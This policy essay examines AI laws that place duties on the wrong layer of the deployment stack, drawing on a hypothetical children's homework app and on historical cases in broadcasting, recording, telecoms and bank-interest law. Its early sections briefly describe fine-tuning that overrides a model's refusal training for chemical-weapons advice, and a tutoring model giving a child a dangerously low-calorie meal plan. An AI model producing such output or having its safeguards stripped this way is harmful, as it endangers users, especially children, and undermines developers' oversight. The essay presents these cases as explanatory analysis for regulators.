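# AI rules that attach to the wrong layer of the deployment stack

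## What does it mean for a rule to attach to the wrong layer?

A rule attaches to the wrong layer when it burdens a company at one layer of the deployment stack for behaviour that a different company determines at another. The deployment stack is the sequence of components and services, from chips to the app a person uses, that together produce an AI system's behaviour. A layer is one part of the stack that a distinct party can control. For example, one firm designs the chips, another trains a model, a third adapts it, a fourth builds an app around it, and an app store puts the app on a phone. Each AI law has to settle who must do something, which is hard because many AI products have several makers like this. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a primer for legislators, reports that US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150 of them.

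### The layers of one product

A hypothetical small company makes a homework-help app for children aged nine to fourteen. It has never trained a model and rents one from a cloud host. A specialist firm adapted that model for tutoring from one that a large developer had put online for anyone to download. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) describes a similar arrangement in healthcare, in which an app developer adapts another organisation's language model and at least four participants contribute to the finished product.

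The bottom layer of the stack consists of the chips and the data centres that house them. Few firms control the chips. Curl and Rozenshtein put Nvidia's share of AI chip design at 80 to 95 per cent, and one supplier, ASML, makes all of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that leading chip factories use. A chip maker can refuse a sale, but it can't tell whether its chips will end up running a homework app or a weapons programme. The cloud host knows more. It bills by use, so it measures computing hours and energy precisely, and it can cut a customer off at once. But it can't tell from those measurements whether an answer is suitable for a ten-year-old.

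The model developer controls base training, the long first round of learning from text, code and images that data suppliers collect and label. Base training produces the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. It takes a vast number of floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic operation, and the total used in training is the usual legal measure of a model's size. The resulting base model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its weights. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers know their models' limitations and common failures but not how others will use them. Open release leaves developers knowing even less about use. A developer that runs its model on its own website can watch for misuse and correct the model for everyone, but it cannot correct copies that people have already downloaded.

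The specialist firm is a downstream modifier, a party that alters a model it did not originally develop. It does this by fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model to change what it can do or how it responds. Because fine-tuning changes the model's weights, it can undo the developer's training. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes a developer that trains its model to refuse to give advice on acquiring chemical weapons, and a later modifier that overrides that training. The modifier may know too little about the underlying model to judge the effects of its changes, and the developer cannot foresee every change that others will make.

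The homework company uses the tuned model through an API, which lets one company's software use a model running on another company's computers. An app that sends its users' requests to another company's model is called a wrapper. The company writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the child's first message, such as an order to guide pupils towards an answer instead of giving it. It also builds the harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and permissions and lets it act in steps. Here the harness might include a web search, a record of the child's past mistakes and permission to email a parent every week. *Position is Power* (2025) treats instructions as a stack of their own, in which the model developer's come first, then those of the company that deploys the model, then the user's. With downloaded weights there may be no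 developer instructions, since whoever runs the copy decides what instructions it gets.

The same company controls the app itself: the sign-up page, the age check, any filter on questions and answers, and the logs. It can read children's questions and the answers they get, but it knows almost nothing about the model's training data. The app store decides whether to list the app, what age rating to give it, and when to remove it, based mostly on a description, a review and complaints. Curl and Rozenshtein write that platforms are the last major chokepoint before harm occurs, though platforms often cannot tell whether AI had any part in what passes through them. The child comes last, choosing the question and seeing only the answer.

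Layers are functions, and one company can perform several. Google is a cloud provider, a data supplier (through YouTube), a model developer and an app maker. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) lists OpenAI as a research lab, a model provider and a chatbot deployer. When one company holds nearly the whole stack, a rule for any layer applies to a company that can also act at the others, so the wrong-layer problem hardly arises. It arises mainly when different companies hold the layers, as with the homework app.

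### One bad answer and four possible sources

Suppose a twelve-year-old with a biology assignment on nutrition asks the app how little a person can eat, and gets back a week's meal plan with dangerously few calories. A fault at any of four layers could produce the same plan. The developer may have trained the base model on data that included extreme diet forums, and never covered the subject in its safety work. The base model may have been cautious until the specialist firm fine-tuned it in a way that rewarded full and obliging answers. Both versions may have been cautious until the homework company's system prompt forbade the model to turn down a homework question. Or the prompt may have been sound, but the app asked for the child's age at sign-up and never passed it on, so the model wrote for an adult.

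To tell these apart, an investigator would have to ask the question again while changing one layer at a time. The base weights are public, so the investigator can test that layer. The tuned weights, the prompt and the logs are private, and Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, point out that the software around even an open model can remain a black box. They also doubt that there is always a single faulty part to find. In their hypothetical example, an employee tells a workplace support chatbot "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the mixture as a mental-health crisis, an open-weight model writes a reply to match, and the employee ends up with a formal report on file. No component has to malfunction dramatically for this to happen, as long as each accepts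 the previous one's output without question.

Curl and Rozenshtein find the same difficulty in liability law, where a standard principle assigns a harm to whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. They imagine a user who relies on false medical advice from an AI system. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the company deploying it could have added warnings, the platform could have labelled the content, and the user could have checked the advice. They concede that reasonable people will disagree about which remedy was cheapest. How much each layer contributes to behaviour is an empirical question, and lawmakers have usually had to choose which layer to regulate before anyone had answered it.

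### Target, trigger and duty

A rule of this kind has three parts. The target is the party the rule places duties on. The trigger is the fact that makes the rule apply, such as a compute figure, a release or a type of service. The duty is what the target must then do. The target and the trigger determine which layer the rule attaches to, though public argument tends to be about whether the duty is too strict or too soft.

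The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, supplies much of the vocabulary. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as the party that develops a system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses a system under its own authority, except for private use. The homework company is therefore the provider of an AI system, a school that adopts the app is a deployer, and a child using it at home is neither. (Many writers, including Reed and colleagues, instead use "deployer" for firms like the homework company.) The European Parliament's research note *AI Act*, updated in October 2026, describes two main tracks, which regulate systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently do many different tasks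 and be built into many systems. Its provider must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also address dangers such as loss of human control. The Commission began to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Among systems, the heaviest duties apply to those classed as high-risk, which either have listed sensitive uses, such as grading pupils or screening job applicants, or serve as safety parts of regulated products. These duties start in December 2027 for the listed uses and in August 2028 for the products.

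The provider's intended purpose for a system determines whether the high-risk rules apply. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (May 2026) would exclude tutoring software that gives pupils feedback as they learn, and software that pupils choose to use themselves. A learning assistant whose end-of-unit reports help a teacher decide grades would be high-risk. The homework app, with the same weights, prompt and harness, could therefore be high-risk or not depending on what its reports are for, though in its ordinary form it probably would not be.

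| Rule | Target | Trigger | Duty | Who this is in the homework example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU general-purpose model rules | Provider of the model | Placing the model on the EU market | Documentation, copyright policy, training summary, with some relief for open-source releases | The model developer |
| EU high-risk rules for education | Mainly the provider of the system | An intended use such as grading or admissions | Risk management and human oversight, among others | The homework company, if its reports feed into grades |
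| EU chatbot disclosure | Provider of the system | Direct interaction with people | Make clear that the user is dealing with AI | The homework company |
| US identity checks for cloud customers (status unsettled) | Cloud host | A foreign customer's use of computing above a threshold | Verify identity and notify the government | The cloud host |

No row in the table deals with a meal plan unfit for a child.

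### When a rule is mismatched

Reed and colleagues start from the idea that a party can fairly be held responsible for a risk only if it can know about the risk and act on it. They adopt a stricter condition from the legal scholars Fraser and Suzor, that the same party must have both abilities at the same time. A rule is mismatched to a risk when its target cannot see or cannot change the behaviour that creates the risk, and the rule does not cover the party that can do both.

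Under the second half of the definition, a law that made both the cloud host and the homework company answer for unsuitable replies would not attach to the wrong layer. The host's share would waste money, but the homework company, which has the means to act, would still have a duty. A rule is also mismatched only in relation to a particular risk. A duty on the model developer to test for help with chemical weapons is well placed as long as the capability comes from base training, but it does nothing about a tutor that addresses a ten-year-old as an adult.

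The definition is less sharp when harm comes from a combination of layers, because there may be no single party that sees and controls enough to prevent it. Reed and colleagues conclude that no single party should carry the full burden in an AI supply chain. They would keep the regulated business that uses the system primarily responsible, and give developers and integrators a share based on their contribution, knowledge, control and power to prevent harm.

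A rule that fits when it is passed can become mismatched later if the risk moves. Controls on chips and cloud computing, for example, are based on the assumption that dangerous abilities need enormous amounts of computation. If better algorithms make those abilities possible on modest hardware, the controls will no longer restrict them. Curl and Rozenshtein suggest that the controls may even hasten this change, and that the efficient models of the Chinese developer DeepSeek may be an unintended result of restricting chips.

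Other rules are misplaced from the start. A failed 2024 California bill would have counted a company that fine-tuned a model as a developer only if it spent more than $10 million on the fine-tuning. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance*, acknowledge that such a threshold gives legal certainty but object that it overlooks firms that change a model's risks without spending much. The tutoring specialist in the homework example would fall far below the threshold no matter how much of the model's caution it had removed. The bill applied to the right sort of company, but spending was the wrong test for deciding which ones to cover.

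Lawmakers sometimes target a stand-in because they can reach it, knowing that the behaviour comes from elsewhere. Most countries have no major model developer. Hacker and colleagues argue that a small state can pass laws that bind foreign developers on paper but can seldom reach their staff or assets, whereas it can enforce its rules against local companies that deploy the models. Calling this an error would be unfair, but whether it works depends on what the stand-in can do. The homework company can rewrite its prompt, add a filter or switch models, although switching is expensive once an app depends on one model's quirks, a form of lock-in that *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes. If the company's only real choice is to put up with the model or close, the rule punishes it for behaviour it can't change.

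A rule on the wrong layer is easy to confuse with one that is poorly enforced. One way to tell them apart is to suppose that every target obeys the rule perfectly. If the harmful answers would stop, the layer is suitable and the problem is enforcement, perhaps because officials cannot observe compliance, no agency has the powers and budget to act, or the penalties do not deter. Larger fines or more inspectors might help. If the answers would continue, but a stricter duty on the same target could stop them, the target is suitable and the duty is too weak. The EU's disclosure duty is too weak for this risk because it only requires the homework company to tell a child that the tutor is an AI, which does not prevent a bad meal plan, although the company could prevent one. The layer is wrong only if no duty on the target would help and another party could act.

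Late rules are also a separate matter, because a delay has no bearing on whether a rule has the right target. The EU, for example, postponed its high-risk duties partly because technical standards and national oversight bodies were not ready, as the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explain.

If there is no law at all, nobody has a duty concerning the risk. Sometimes that is deliberate, as with the minimal-risk systems that the EU AI Act leaves unregulated, and older law may still apply. In an example from Curl and Rozenshtein, a lawyer must check citations whether they come from a legal database or a language model. A missing law is easier to notice than a mismatched one, because a mismatched law still comes with compliance reports and a regulator to receive them. The parent who complains about the meal plan may have to go through both before finding that neither concerns the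 company that could have prevented the problem.

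## How did broadcasting law come to miss online video and political advertising?

US broadcasting law put its duties on one layer of the media system, the station that sends a programme over the air. The duties fell on the station's licence holder and applied when the station was used. This worked for most of the twentieth century, when a politician who wanted to appear on screen before millions of voters had to go through a station. Online video gave politicians another way to reach those voters, but the duties stayed with the stations. Congress and the courts had reasons for leaving them there, though some were better than others.

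### Scarce frequencies

The equal-time rule dates from 1927 and is now in section 315 of the Communications Act. A station that lets one legally qualified candidate use its airwaves must offer rivals for the same office comparable time and placement, and it may not censor what they say. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses stations, developed the broader fairness doctrine case by case. It required stations to cover public issues and present opposing views fairly, at their own expense if no sponsor would pay.

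The U.S. Supreme Court gave the classic defence of both duties in *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969). In 1964 a Pennsylvania radio station carried a broadcast in which a preacher, Billy James Hargis, attacked Fred Cook, who had written a hostile book about the politician Barry Goldwater. Cook asked for free time to reply, the station refused, and the FCC ordered it to give him the time. The broadcasters argued that the First Amendment let them choose what to air on their frequencies and whom to exclude.

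The Court began by observing that two stations on one frequency drown each other out. Before 1927, the government could not stop anyone from transmitting, and the result was chaos. So the government has to license some speakers and silence the rest. If a hundred people want licences and there are ten frequencies, the ten who get them have no better constitutional claim than the other ninety. The government may therefore treat a licence holder as a proxy for the community and make it share the frequency. On this view, the audience's right to hear a range of ideas outranks the broadcaster's right to choose what to air.

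This argument depends on a fact about transmission, so it fails for media where that fact doesn't hold. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), five years after *Red Lion*, the Court struck down a Florida law that gave candidates a right of reply in newspapers. The *Red Lion* Court had called it speculative that stations would avoid controversy to escape the duty to give reply time, but said it could reconsider if that happened. In 1987 the FCC dropped the fairness doctrine, having concluded that it discouraged coverage of controversial issues and that audiences had far more outlets than before. Equal time survived because Congress had written it into a statute.

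The U.S. Supreme Court considered the internet in *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997), a case about a law that made it a crime to knowingly send indecent material to minors online. The Court listed three things that had justified special rules for broadcasting: a long history of regulation, scarce frequencies, and the way broadcasts intrude into the home. It found none of them online. The internet had perhaps 40 million users at the time, and the Court said it offered "relatively unlimited, low-cost capacity for communication of all kinds". Some critics reply that the Court was judging an internet still in its infancy, as Brotman and Hawkins (2019) record. A few companies now decide much of what people see there. This is a kind of scarcity, but of attention rather than frequencies, and *Red Lion* did not rely on it.

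Reno struck down criminal penalties for speech but did not decide whether Congress could require the buyer of an online political advertisement to disclose who paid for it.

### Election advertising after 2002

Congress faced that question, in a smaller form, in the Bipartisan Campaign Reform Act of 2002. Interest groups had been running television advertisements that attacked a candidate just before an election but avoided phrases such as "vote against", and so escaped the rules on campaign spending. The act created a new category for them, the "electioneering communication". An advertisement falls into it if it

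- goes out by broadcast, cable or satellite;
- refers to a clearly identified candidate for federal office;
- runs within 60 days before a general election or 30 days before a primary; and
- can reach at least 50,000 people in the state or district concerned, unless the race is for president or vice-president.

Anyone who spends more than $10,000 a year on such advertisements must report it to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). The act also stopped companies and unions from paying for them out of general funds, until the Supreme Court struck down that part in *Citizens United* (2010).

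Only the first condition concerns the means of delivery, and it alone excludes an identical film shown on YouTube the week before a vote. The other three describe what the advertisement says, when it runs and whom it reaches. Congress chose the media where the money was being spent. Spectrum scarcity can't explain the choice, since cable does not use broadcast frequencies. When opponents complained in *McConnell v. FEC* (2003) that the act did not cover print or the internet, the Court answered that the evidence amply justified the line Congress had drawn.

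Political advertising money then moved online. Borrell Associates, an advertising research firm, put online political advertising at about $159 million in 2012 and $1.4 billion in 2016, when broadcast television took $4.4 billion. Another firm, eMarketer, forecast $3.46 billion for digital advertising and $7.06 billion for traditional television in 2024. The two firms count differently, so the figures give only a rough idea of growth. Nearly half of the forecast digital total, $1.56 billion, was for connected television, which is video delivered to a television set over the internet. Two neighbours could see the same attack advertisement on their televisions on the same evening, but it would count as an electioneering communication only for the one watching on cable.

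The law covers some online political advertising. An advertisement that openly urges a vote for or against a candidate carries reporting duties in any medium, and FEC rules require many paid online advertisements to name their sponsor. The law misses online advertisements of the kind the 2002 act was written to catch, which criticise a candidate shortly before polling day without mentioning voting. In the terms used for AI rules, the act had the right target, because whoever pays for an advertisement knows who is paying, but its trigger was too narrow.

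### An AI label for television and radio

The FCC faced the same limit when it turned to AI. In May 2024 its chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, circulated a plan to consider requiring disclosure of AI-generated content in political advertisements. The plan covered candidate and issue advertisements and would ask whether stations should have to give notice on air as well as in their public files (FCC, 2024). The agency released the formal proposal on 25 July after a 3–2 party-line vote, according to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Proposes Labeling and Disclosure Rules for AI-Generated Content in Political Ads* (2024). The duties would have applied to radio and television broadcasters and certain other licensees, but not to social media, streaming video or podcasts, which were outside the agency's reach.

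Even on television, stations were poorly placed to disclose the use of AI. A station does not make the advertisements it carries and cannot reliably tell by watching one whether AI was used to make it. Section 315 also forbids it to censor a candidate's message. It could add a label, but only if the buyer told it the truth. The law firm Pillsbury raised a harder case, in which a station receives a programme from a national network, has no information from the advertiser and cannot insert a notice. The campaign or its advertising agency would have been a better source, because it knew whether AI had been used.

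Commissioner Brendan Carr, one of the two dissenters, objected that regulating stations but not their "largely unregulated online competitors" would worsen existing asymmetries, as TV Tech's *FCC’s Carr Opposes Effort to Require Disclosure of AI-Content in Political Ads* reported. He also predicted that lawyers would tell clients to label every political advertisement, to be safe. The free-speech group FIRE (2024) argued that the matter belonged to the FEC, which has historically regulated campaign communications and was already considering it.

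But Axios (2024) reported in August that the FEC's chairman, Sean Cooksey, was proposing to close a petition on AI in political advertising, while the agency disputed the FCC's right to act. In September the FEC declined to write a new rule and said that its existing ban on fraudulently impersonating a candidate or party applied whatever the technology. The FCC did not adopt its proposal before the November election. Carr became FCC chairman in January 2025, and no final rule appears to have followed. So the United States never tested the FCC's label, which would have applied to an advertisement on the evening news but not to the same advertisement on a phone. Viewers might have taken the missing label online as a sign that the advertisement was genuine.

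### The interview that moved to YouTube

The equal-time rule reached the same limit in February 2026. Congress has exempted "bona fide" news programmes, including news interviews, from the rule since 1959. The FCC refused to exempt Jack Paar's late-night show in 1960, but its staff exempted the interviews on Jay Leno's in 2006, and the industry came to assume that all talk shows were exempt. *Unequal Enforcement Of The Equal Time Rule* (Terry and Ugland, 2026) recounts that the agency had read the exemption broadly enough to include Howard Stern's old radio show. In a notice on 21 January 2026, the FCC (2026) rejected the industry's assumption. It said it had seen no evidence that any current talk show's interviews would qualify, and that a programme with partisan motives would not. It added that the rules "do not apply to cable channels or other forms of distribution".

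On 16 February Stephen Colbert told viewers of CBS's *The Late Show* that the network's lawyers had stopped the programme from airing an interview with James Talarico, a Texas Democrat running for the US Senate. Early voting in the primary began the next day. The fifteen-minute interview went to YouTube instead. JURIST's *US dispatch* (2026) reports that CBS said it had not forbidden the broadcast and had only given legal guidance that it might entitle Talarico's opponents, including Jasmine Crockett, to equal time. Colbert replied that the lawyers had said "in no uncertain terms" that the interview could not air.

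On either account, moving the interview to YouTube removed the duty, even though the host, guest, questions and company were the same. Crockett gained no right to appear on the programme or its YouTube page.

| Measure | Audience | Source |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube, first 18 hours | 3 million views | TheWrap |
| YouTube, by the morning of Wednesday 18 February | More than 5 million views | Bauder |
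| YouTube, later total | More than 8 million views | JURIST |
| CBS, average for the week, including one repeat | 2.51 million viewers | LateNighter |
| CBS, Tuesday's programme about the dispute | 3 million viewers | LateNighter |

The early YouTube count comes from TheWrap's *Colbert’s James Talarico Interview Hits 3 Million YouTube Views*. Bauder (2026) reported in *Colbert’s CBS protest on YouTube viewed over 5 million times* that the Wednesday figure was roughly double the programme's usual nightly audience. The television figures are from the ratings company Nielsen, as reported by LateNighter (2026), and include three days of delayed viewing. The interview never aired on television, so its YouTube views are compared with the audience it would probably have had there.

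That comparison makes YouTube's audience look larger than it was. YouTube counts plays of a clip, which may be short, repeated or from another country, whereas Nielsen estimates the average number of people watching. The dispute also drew attention to the interview, and a typical late-night clip would not do as well. Still, the episode shows that a candidate can reach a broadcast-sized audience with no equal-time duty attached. Talarico's campaign reported raising $2.5 million in the following 24 hours.

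The new reading of the rule seems to have reduced candidates' appearances on broadcast television. The FCC began investigating ABC's daytime talk show *The View* that month, after Talarico appeared on it. By July the programme had cut its bookings of candidates, according to Tani (2026) in *‘The View’ throttles back political candidate bookings following FCC inquiry*. One programme's bookings are thin evidence, but the cut is the kind of self-censorship that the Red Lion judges had thought speculative. ABC maintains that the FCC exempted *The View* in 2002 and has asked it to confirm this. When the FCC (2026) invited comments on ABC's request, it also asked whether the equal-time statute is constitutional. It had received more than 77,000 comments by early July, according to Noveck (2026) in *ABC fights back against FCC regulators in dispute over 'The View'*.

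### Europe's two extensions

The European Union started from a similar position. Its 1989 television directive covered broadcasters, and viewers later moved to other services. The EU widened the directive twice in response, each time dropping the duties it thought unsuited to the new service.

| Service added | Commission's proposal | Adoption | Deadline for national law | Television duties that did not carry over |
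|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-demand services, such as a catch-up library | December 2005 | December 2007 | December 2009 | Limits on advertising time, the right of reply, free access to major events |
| Video-sharing platforms, such as YouTube | May 2016 | November 2018 | September 2020 | The same three, and the duty to promote European works |

The first extension therefore took about two years to negotiate and the second about two and a half, and each took about four years to reach its deadline in national law. The delay for platforms was longer. YouTube opened in 2005, while the EU was preparing the first extension, but the directive did not cover it until 2018. More than twenty member states then missed the 2020 deadline. Ireland, which supervises YouTube because the company's European base is there, adopted its binding code only in October 2024, and the most detailed parts took effect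 in July 2025.

The EU put lighter duties on on-demand services because viewers choose what to watch and when. Platforms organise videos that other people make, so the 2018 directive requires them to take measures within their control, such as age checks, parental controls and tools for reporting videos, to protect children from harmful material and the public from incitement to hatred or violence. It does not make them responsible for each video in the way a broadcaster is responsible for each programme. A right of reply would fit badly on a company that did not choose the video, although a person defamed in it may need that right as much as someone defamed in a broadcast.

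Europe's example applies only partly to the American case. The directive contained no equal-time rule for candidates, so the EU never had to extend one, and member states set their own rules on political balance. A separate EU regulation, most of which has applied since October 2025, covers political advertisements in any medium and divides the duties among sponsors, agencies and publishers. This closes the gap in the American definition, but Google and Meta stopped selling political advertisements in the EU rather than comply.

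### The case for rules tied to a channel

A defender of the American arrangement can say that equal time was a condition attached to a free licence to use a scarce public resource, not a general theory of fair elections, and that it should not apply to anyone without such a licence. The constitutional cases support this. An equal-time rule for YouTube would be much more like the Florida newspaper law than the broadcasting rules upheld in *Red Lion*, and in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about what to show in its main feeds as protected expression. Disclosure duties can also fail if they fall on the wrong party. Maryland required websites that carried political advertisements, including newspapers' sites, to publish details of the buyers and keep records for inspection. In 2019 a federal appeals court held the law unconstitutional as applied to the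 newspapers that had sued, partly because it burdened publishers instead of the people buying the advertisements.

Broadcasting also kept its reach for longer than its critics tend to acknowledge. Traditional television was still expected to receive about twice as much political ad spending as digital media in 2024. Stations are few, have known owners and keep public files that a rival campaign can read. Lawmakers writing a rule for all online video would first have to decide whether the "station" is the platform, the channel's owner or the person speaking, and most channel owners and speakers have no compliance department.

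Events in 2026 add a stronger reason for caution. The FCC ordered an early review of the licences of ABC's eight stations, which were not due for review until October 2028. It cited the network's diversity policies, but the order followed months of jokes about President Trump by the ABC host Jimmy Kimmel. On 25 November a federal district judge, Loren AliKhan, blocked the review as retaliation for protected speech and called it "not a close case" (Butts, 2026, *FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court Loss*). FCC chairman Carr says the agency will appeal. A regulator that can threaten a speaker's licence can influence what the speaker says, and extending that power to online video would put far more speech within its reach. Press groups want the regulator to have less of this power even over television. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2026) told the FCC that if it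 read the news exemptions narrowly, the equal-time rule could itself raise serious First Amendment problems.

Leaving the duties with stations alone puts them at a disadvantage, because they compete for viewers and advertisers with services that don't have those duties. Carr made this complaint about the AI label in 2024, yet the January 2026 notice, issued under his chairmanship, increased the disadvantage for talk shows. Carr could answer that Congress wrote the equal-time rule, whereas the AI label would have been the agency's own invention. Stations must also offer candidates their lowest advertising rates. In 2026 FCC staff tried to extend the discount to committees tied to candidates. An appeals court blocked the change (Winslow, 2026, *Federal Appeals Court Blocks FCC’s Political Ad Rules*), and the Supreme Court later suspended that ruling (Law360, *High Court Puts 4th Circ. Political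 Ad Rate Ruling On Ice*).

The scarcity of frequencies is a good reason for limiting equal time to broadcasters, but a much weaker one for leaving online advertisements out of the 2002 definition of "electioneering communications". Disclosure of who paid for an advertisement never depended on scarce frequencies, and in *Citizens United* eight of the nine justices upheld the disclosure rules even as the Court struck down the ban on corporate spending. Congress could keep the definition's target, dates and reporting threshold, and add paid online advertisements to the list of channels. The Honest Ads Act, a bipartisan 2017 bill that Congress did not pass, would have done this and required the largest platforms to keep public records of political advertisements from anyone spending more than $500 a year.

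## Where else has this happened, and what causes it?

Lawmakers could justify the target of broadcasting law by the scarcity of frequencies, but they had other reasons for the targets they chose in home recording, telecoms and bank deposits. In each field, people later did much the same thing through a product that the rule did not cover. Congress left the gap in home recording open, the EU redefined its telecoms services, and the United States repealed its caps on deposit interest.

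### Digital recorders and the personal computer

When digital recorders reached consumers in the 1980s, record companies worried that a single disc could supply thousands of near-perfect copies. Cassettes pick up more hiss each time they are copied, but digital copies barely degrade. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 required every "digital audio recording device" to include the Serial Copy Management System, which reads codes attached to a recording and blocks copies of copies. Makers and importers also had to pay royalties.

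Whether the rule applied depended on two linked definitions. A device counted only if its recording function was designed or marketed mainly for copying music, and it had to copy from a "digital musical recording", meaning an object that holds sounds and little else, such as a compact disc. A personal computer didn't count as a recording device because its main purpose is to run programs, and its hard drive didn't count as a digital musical recording because it holds programs as well as songs.

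Music soon moved onto computers anyway. The MP3 format shrank a song to about a twelfth of its original size, and in 1998 Diamond Multimedia released the Rio, a cassette-sized player that held about an hour of music copied from a computer. The record companies' trade association sued to block it. Judge O'Scannlain explained in *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc* (1999) that the act did not cover the Rio because it copied only from hard drives. The act also covered machines that record from transmissions such as radio, but the Rio could not do that. The lower court had warned that anyone could evade the act by passing music through a computer. O'Scannlain accepted that this might be true but wrote that the act "seems to have been expressly designed to create this loophole". In an affidavit produced by Diamond, someone involved in the negotiations said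 the computer industry would have fought the bill if it had covered computers.

Putting the copy-control system in the Rio would have achieved nothing. MP3 files generally carried no codes for it to read, and the system treats a file without codes as an original that anyone may copy. The Rio could not send its files to a computer or another device, so it already allowed less copying than the system would have permitted. The uncontrolled copying took place on the computer, which the act exempted.

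The cost of that copying is less certain. The record companies predicted that internet piracy would soon cost them more than the $300 million a year they attributed to older forms of piracy. Critics answered that a person who takes a free song might never have paid for it.

Congress has not extended the Audio Home Recording Act to computers. In 2020 a federal appeals court applied the act's definitions to in-car systems that copied compact discs onto hard drives, and found that the act did not cover them either. Record companies have instead used general copyright law against file-sharing services such as Napster. That law depends on what someone does with a song, whichever machine they use.

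### Email and the conveyance of signals

From 2002, EU telecoms duties applied to "electronic communications services", which had to consist "wholly or mainly in the conveyance of signals". Under this test, the duties reached the right company as long as the same firm ran the wires and sold the telephone service. The internet split those roles, so an internet provider carries the signals of an email while a company such as Google runs the mailbox.

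In July 2012 Germany's network regulator asked Google to register Gmail as a telecoms service. Registration would have brought other duties, including control of security risks and cooperation with security authorities (Clifford Chance, 2020). A court in Cologne sided with the regulator. Google appealed, and in 2018 the appeal court referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled for Google in June 2019. The Court held the users' internet providers and the network operators responsible for transmission, according to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq. Gmail does not itself provide internet access, and the law firm Wiggin notes that Google's ownership of some networks did not turn all its web services into telecoms services.

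Eight days earlier, the same court had ruled against Skype in a case about SkypeOut, a paid feature for calling ordinary telephone numbers. Skype also relied on other companies' networks, but it paid telephone companies to connect the calls and was responsible to its customers for the service. The law firm Bird & Bird says Skype was in effect reselling the conveyance of signals as its own. The two judgments left the status of messaging apps undecided, though the firm thought regulators would now find it hard to bring them under telecoms rules.

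An internet provider can secure its lines, but it cannot change how Gmail protects a mailbox. The telecoms duties applied to the provider but not to Google, the company that could reduce that risk. EU data-protection rules still covered Google throughout.

The EU had replaced the definition before the Court interpreted it. The European Electronic Communications Code, adopted in December 2018 with a deadline of December 2020 for national law, added a category called "interpersonal communications services", which let a limited number of people exchange information directly and choose who receives it. The lawyer Kate McKenna and a colleague expected both Gmail and Skype to fall within this category. The Code gives lighter duties to services that do not use telephone numbers and exempts them from the general authorisation that telecoms companies need. Gmail therefore came under telecoms law but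 did not have to register, a duty Google had resisted for seven years.

### Bank interest and money-market funds

The Banking Act of 1933 banned interest on checking accounts and required the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to cap the rates banks paid on savings. Federal Reserve History's *Interest Rate Controls (Regulation Q)* (2025) traces the cap, which became known as Regulation Q, to a belief that banks in the 1920s had competed too hard for deposits, then bought risky investments to pay the rates they had promised. For three decades the cap hardly mattered. In 1936 banks could pay up to 2.5 per cent on savings, while short-term government debt paid less than 0.25 per cent. By 1966 that debt paid nearly 5 per cent, and banks began to struggle to keep their depositors, with some giving away toasters and umbrellas.

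Money-market funds, which first opened in the early 1970s, gave savers an alternative to bank deposits. A fund pools savers' money, buys short-term debt from governments, banks and companies, and passes on the interest. It keeps its shares at a steady dollar each, and many funds let customers write cheques, so holding shares felt much like having a bank account, but without deposit insurance. In 1979 the Bowery Savings Bank asked the Justice Department whether this arrangement broke the ban on taking deposits outside the banking system. The department replied, according to Federal Reserve History's *Money Market Mutual Funds* (2025), that the customers were shareholders who bore the risk of loss, and that writing cheques was a "formality" that did not make them depositors.

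The Congressional Research Service (1982), which advises the US Congress, recorded the funds' growth.

| End of month | Assets of money-market funds | Accounts |
|---|---|---|
| December 1974 | $1.7 billion | Not available |
| December 1975 | $3.7 billion | 0.2 million |
| December 1977 | $3.9 billion | 0.2 million |
| December 1979 | $45.2 billion | 2.3 million |
| December 1980 | $74.4 billion | 4.7 million |
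| June 1981 | $126.5 billion | 7.6 million |
| September 1982 | $223.2 billion | 12.9 million |

The timing is good evidence that the cap drove savers out. The cap and the funds both existed throughout the period, but the Richmond Fed found that the funds' assets stayed between $3 billion and $4 billion until late 1977, when market rates began to climb. Computers that could work out the value of every account daily also contributed, according to the Congressional Research Service. Some of the money returned to large banks because the funds bought their certificates of deposit, but small banks got little of it back.

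Congress responded in 1980 with a law that began to phase out the caps on savings rates. A 1982 law created a bank account that could pay market rates immediately. *On the Offensive* (1983), from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, reports that the new accounts attracted more than $333 billion by early April 1983. Perhaps $70 billion of that came from outside the banking system, including about $40 billion from money-market funds. The rest was mostly money savers already had in banks. Taxable money-market funds, which held $232 billion in mid-December, lost over $50 billion.

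The loss did not last, and the industry that the cap had helped to create grew without it. The magazine Financial History (2024) puts the funds' assets at $1 trillion in 1997 and over $6 trillion in 2024.

Paul Volcker, who chaired the Federal Reserve, had wanted Congress to make the funds hold reserves, as banks had to. He saw "a clear logical case for closing a gap". The funds and their regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, persuaded Congress that the funds differed enough from banks to stay exempt. In September 2008 one fund lost money on debt from the failed investment bank Lehman Brothers. Investors then pulled more than $400 billion out of funds that held company debt, and the Federal Reserve had to make emergency loans, as it did again in 2020. Reserve requirements alone might not have prevented either run, but savers had moved a bank-like activity outside the system of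 insurance and emergency lending that Congress had built for banks.

### Old powers, narrow definitions and stand-ins

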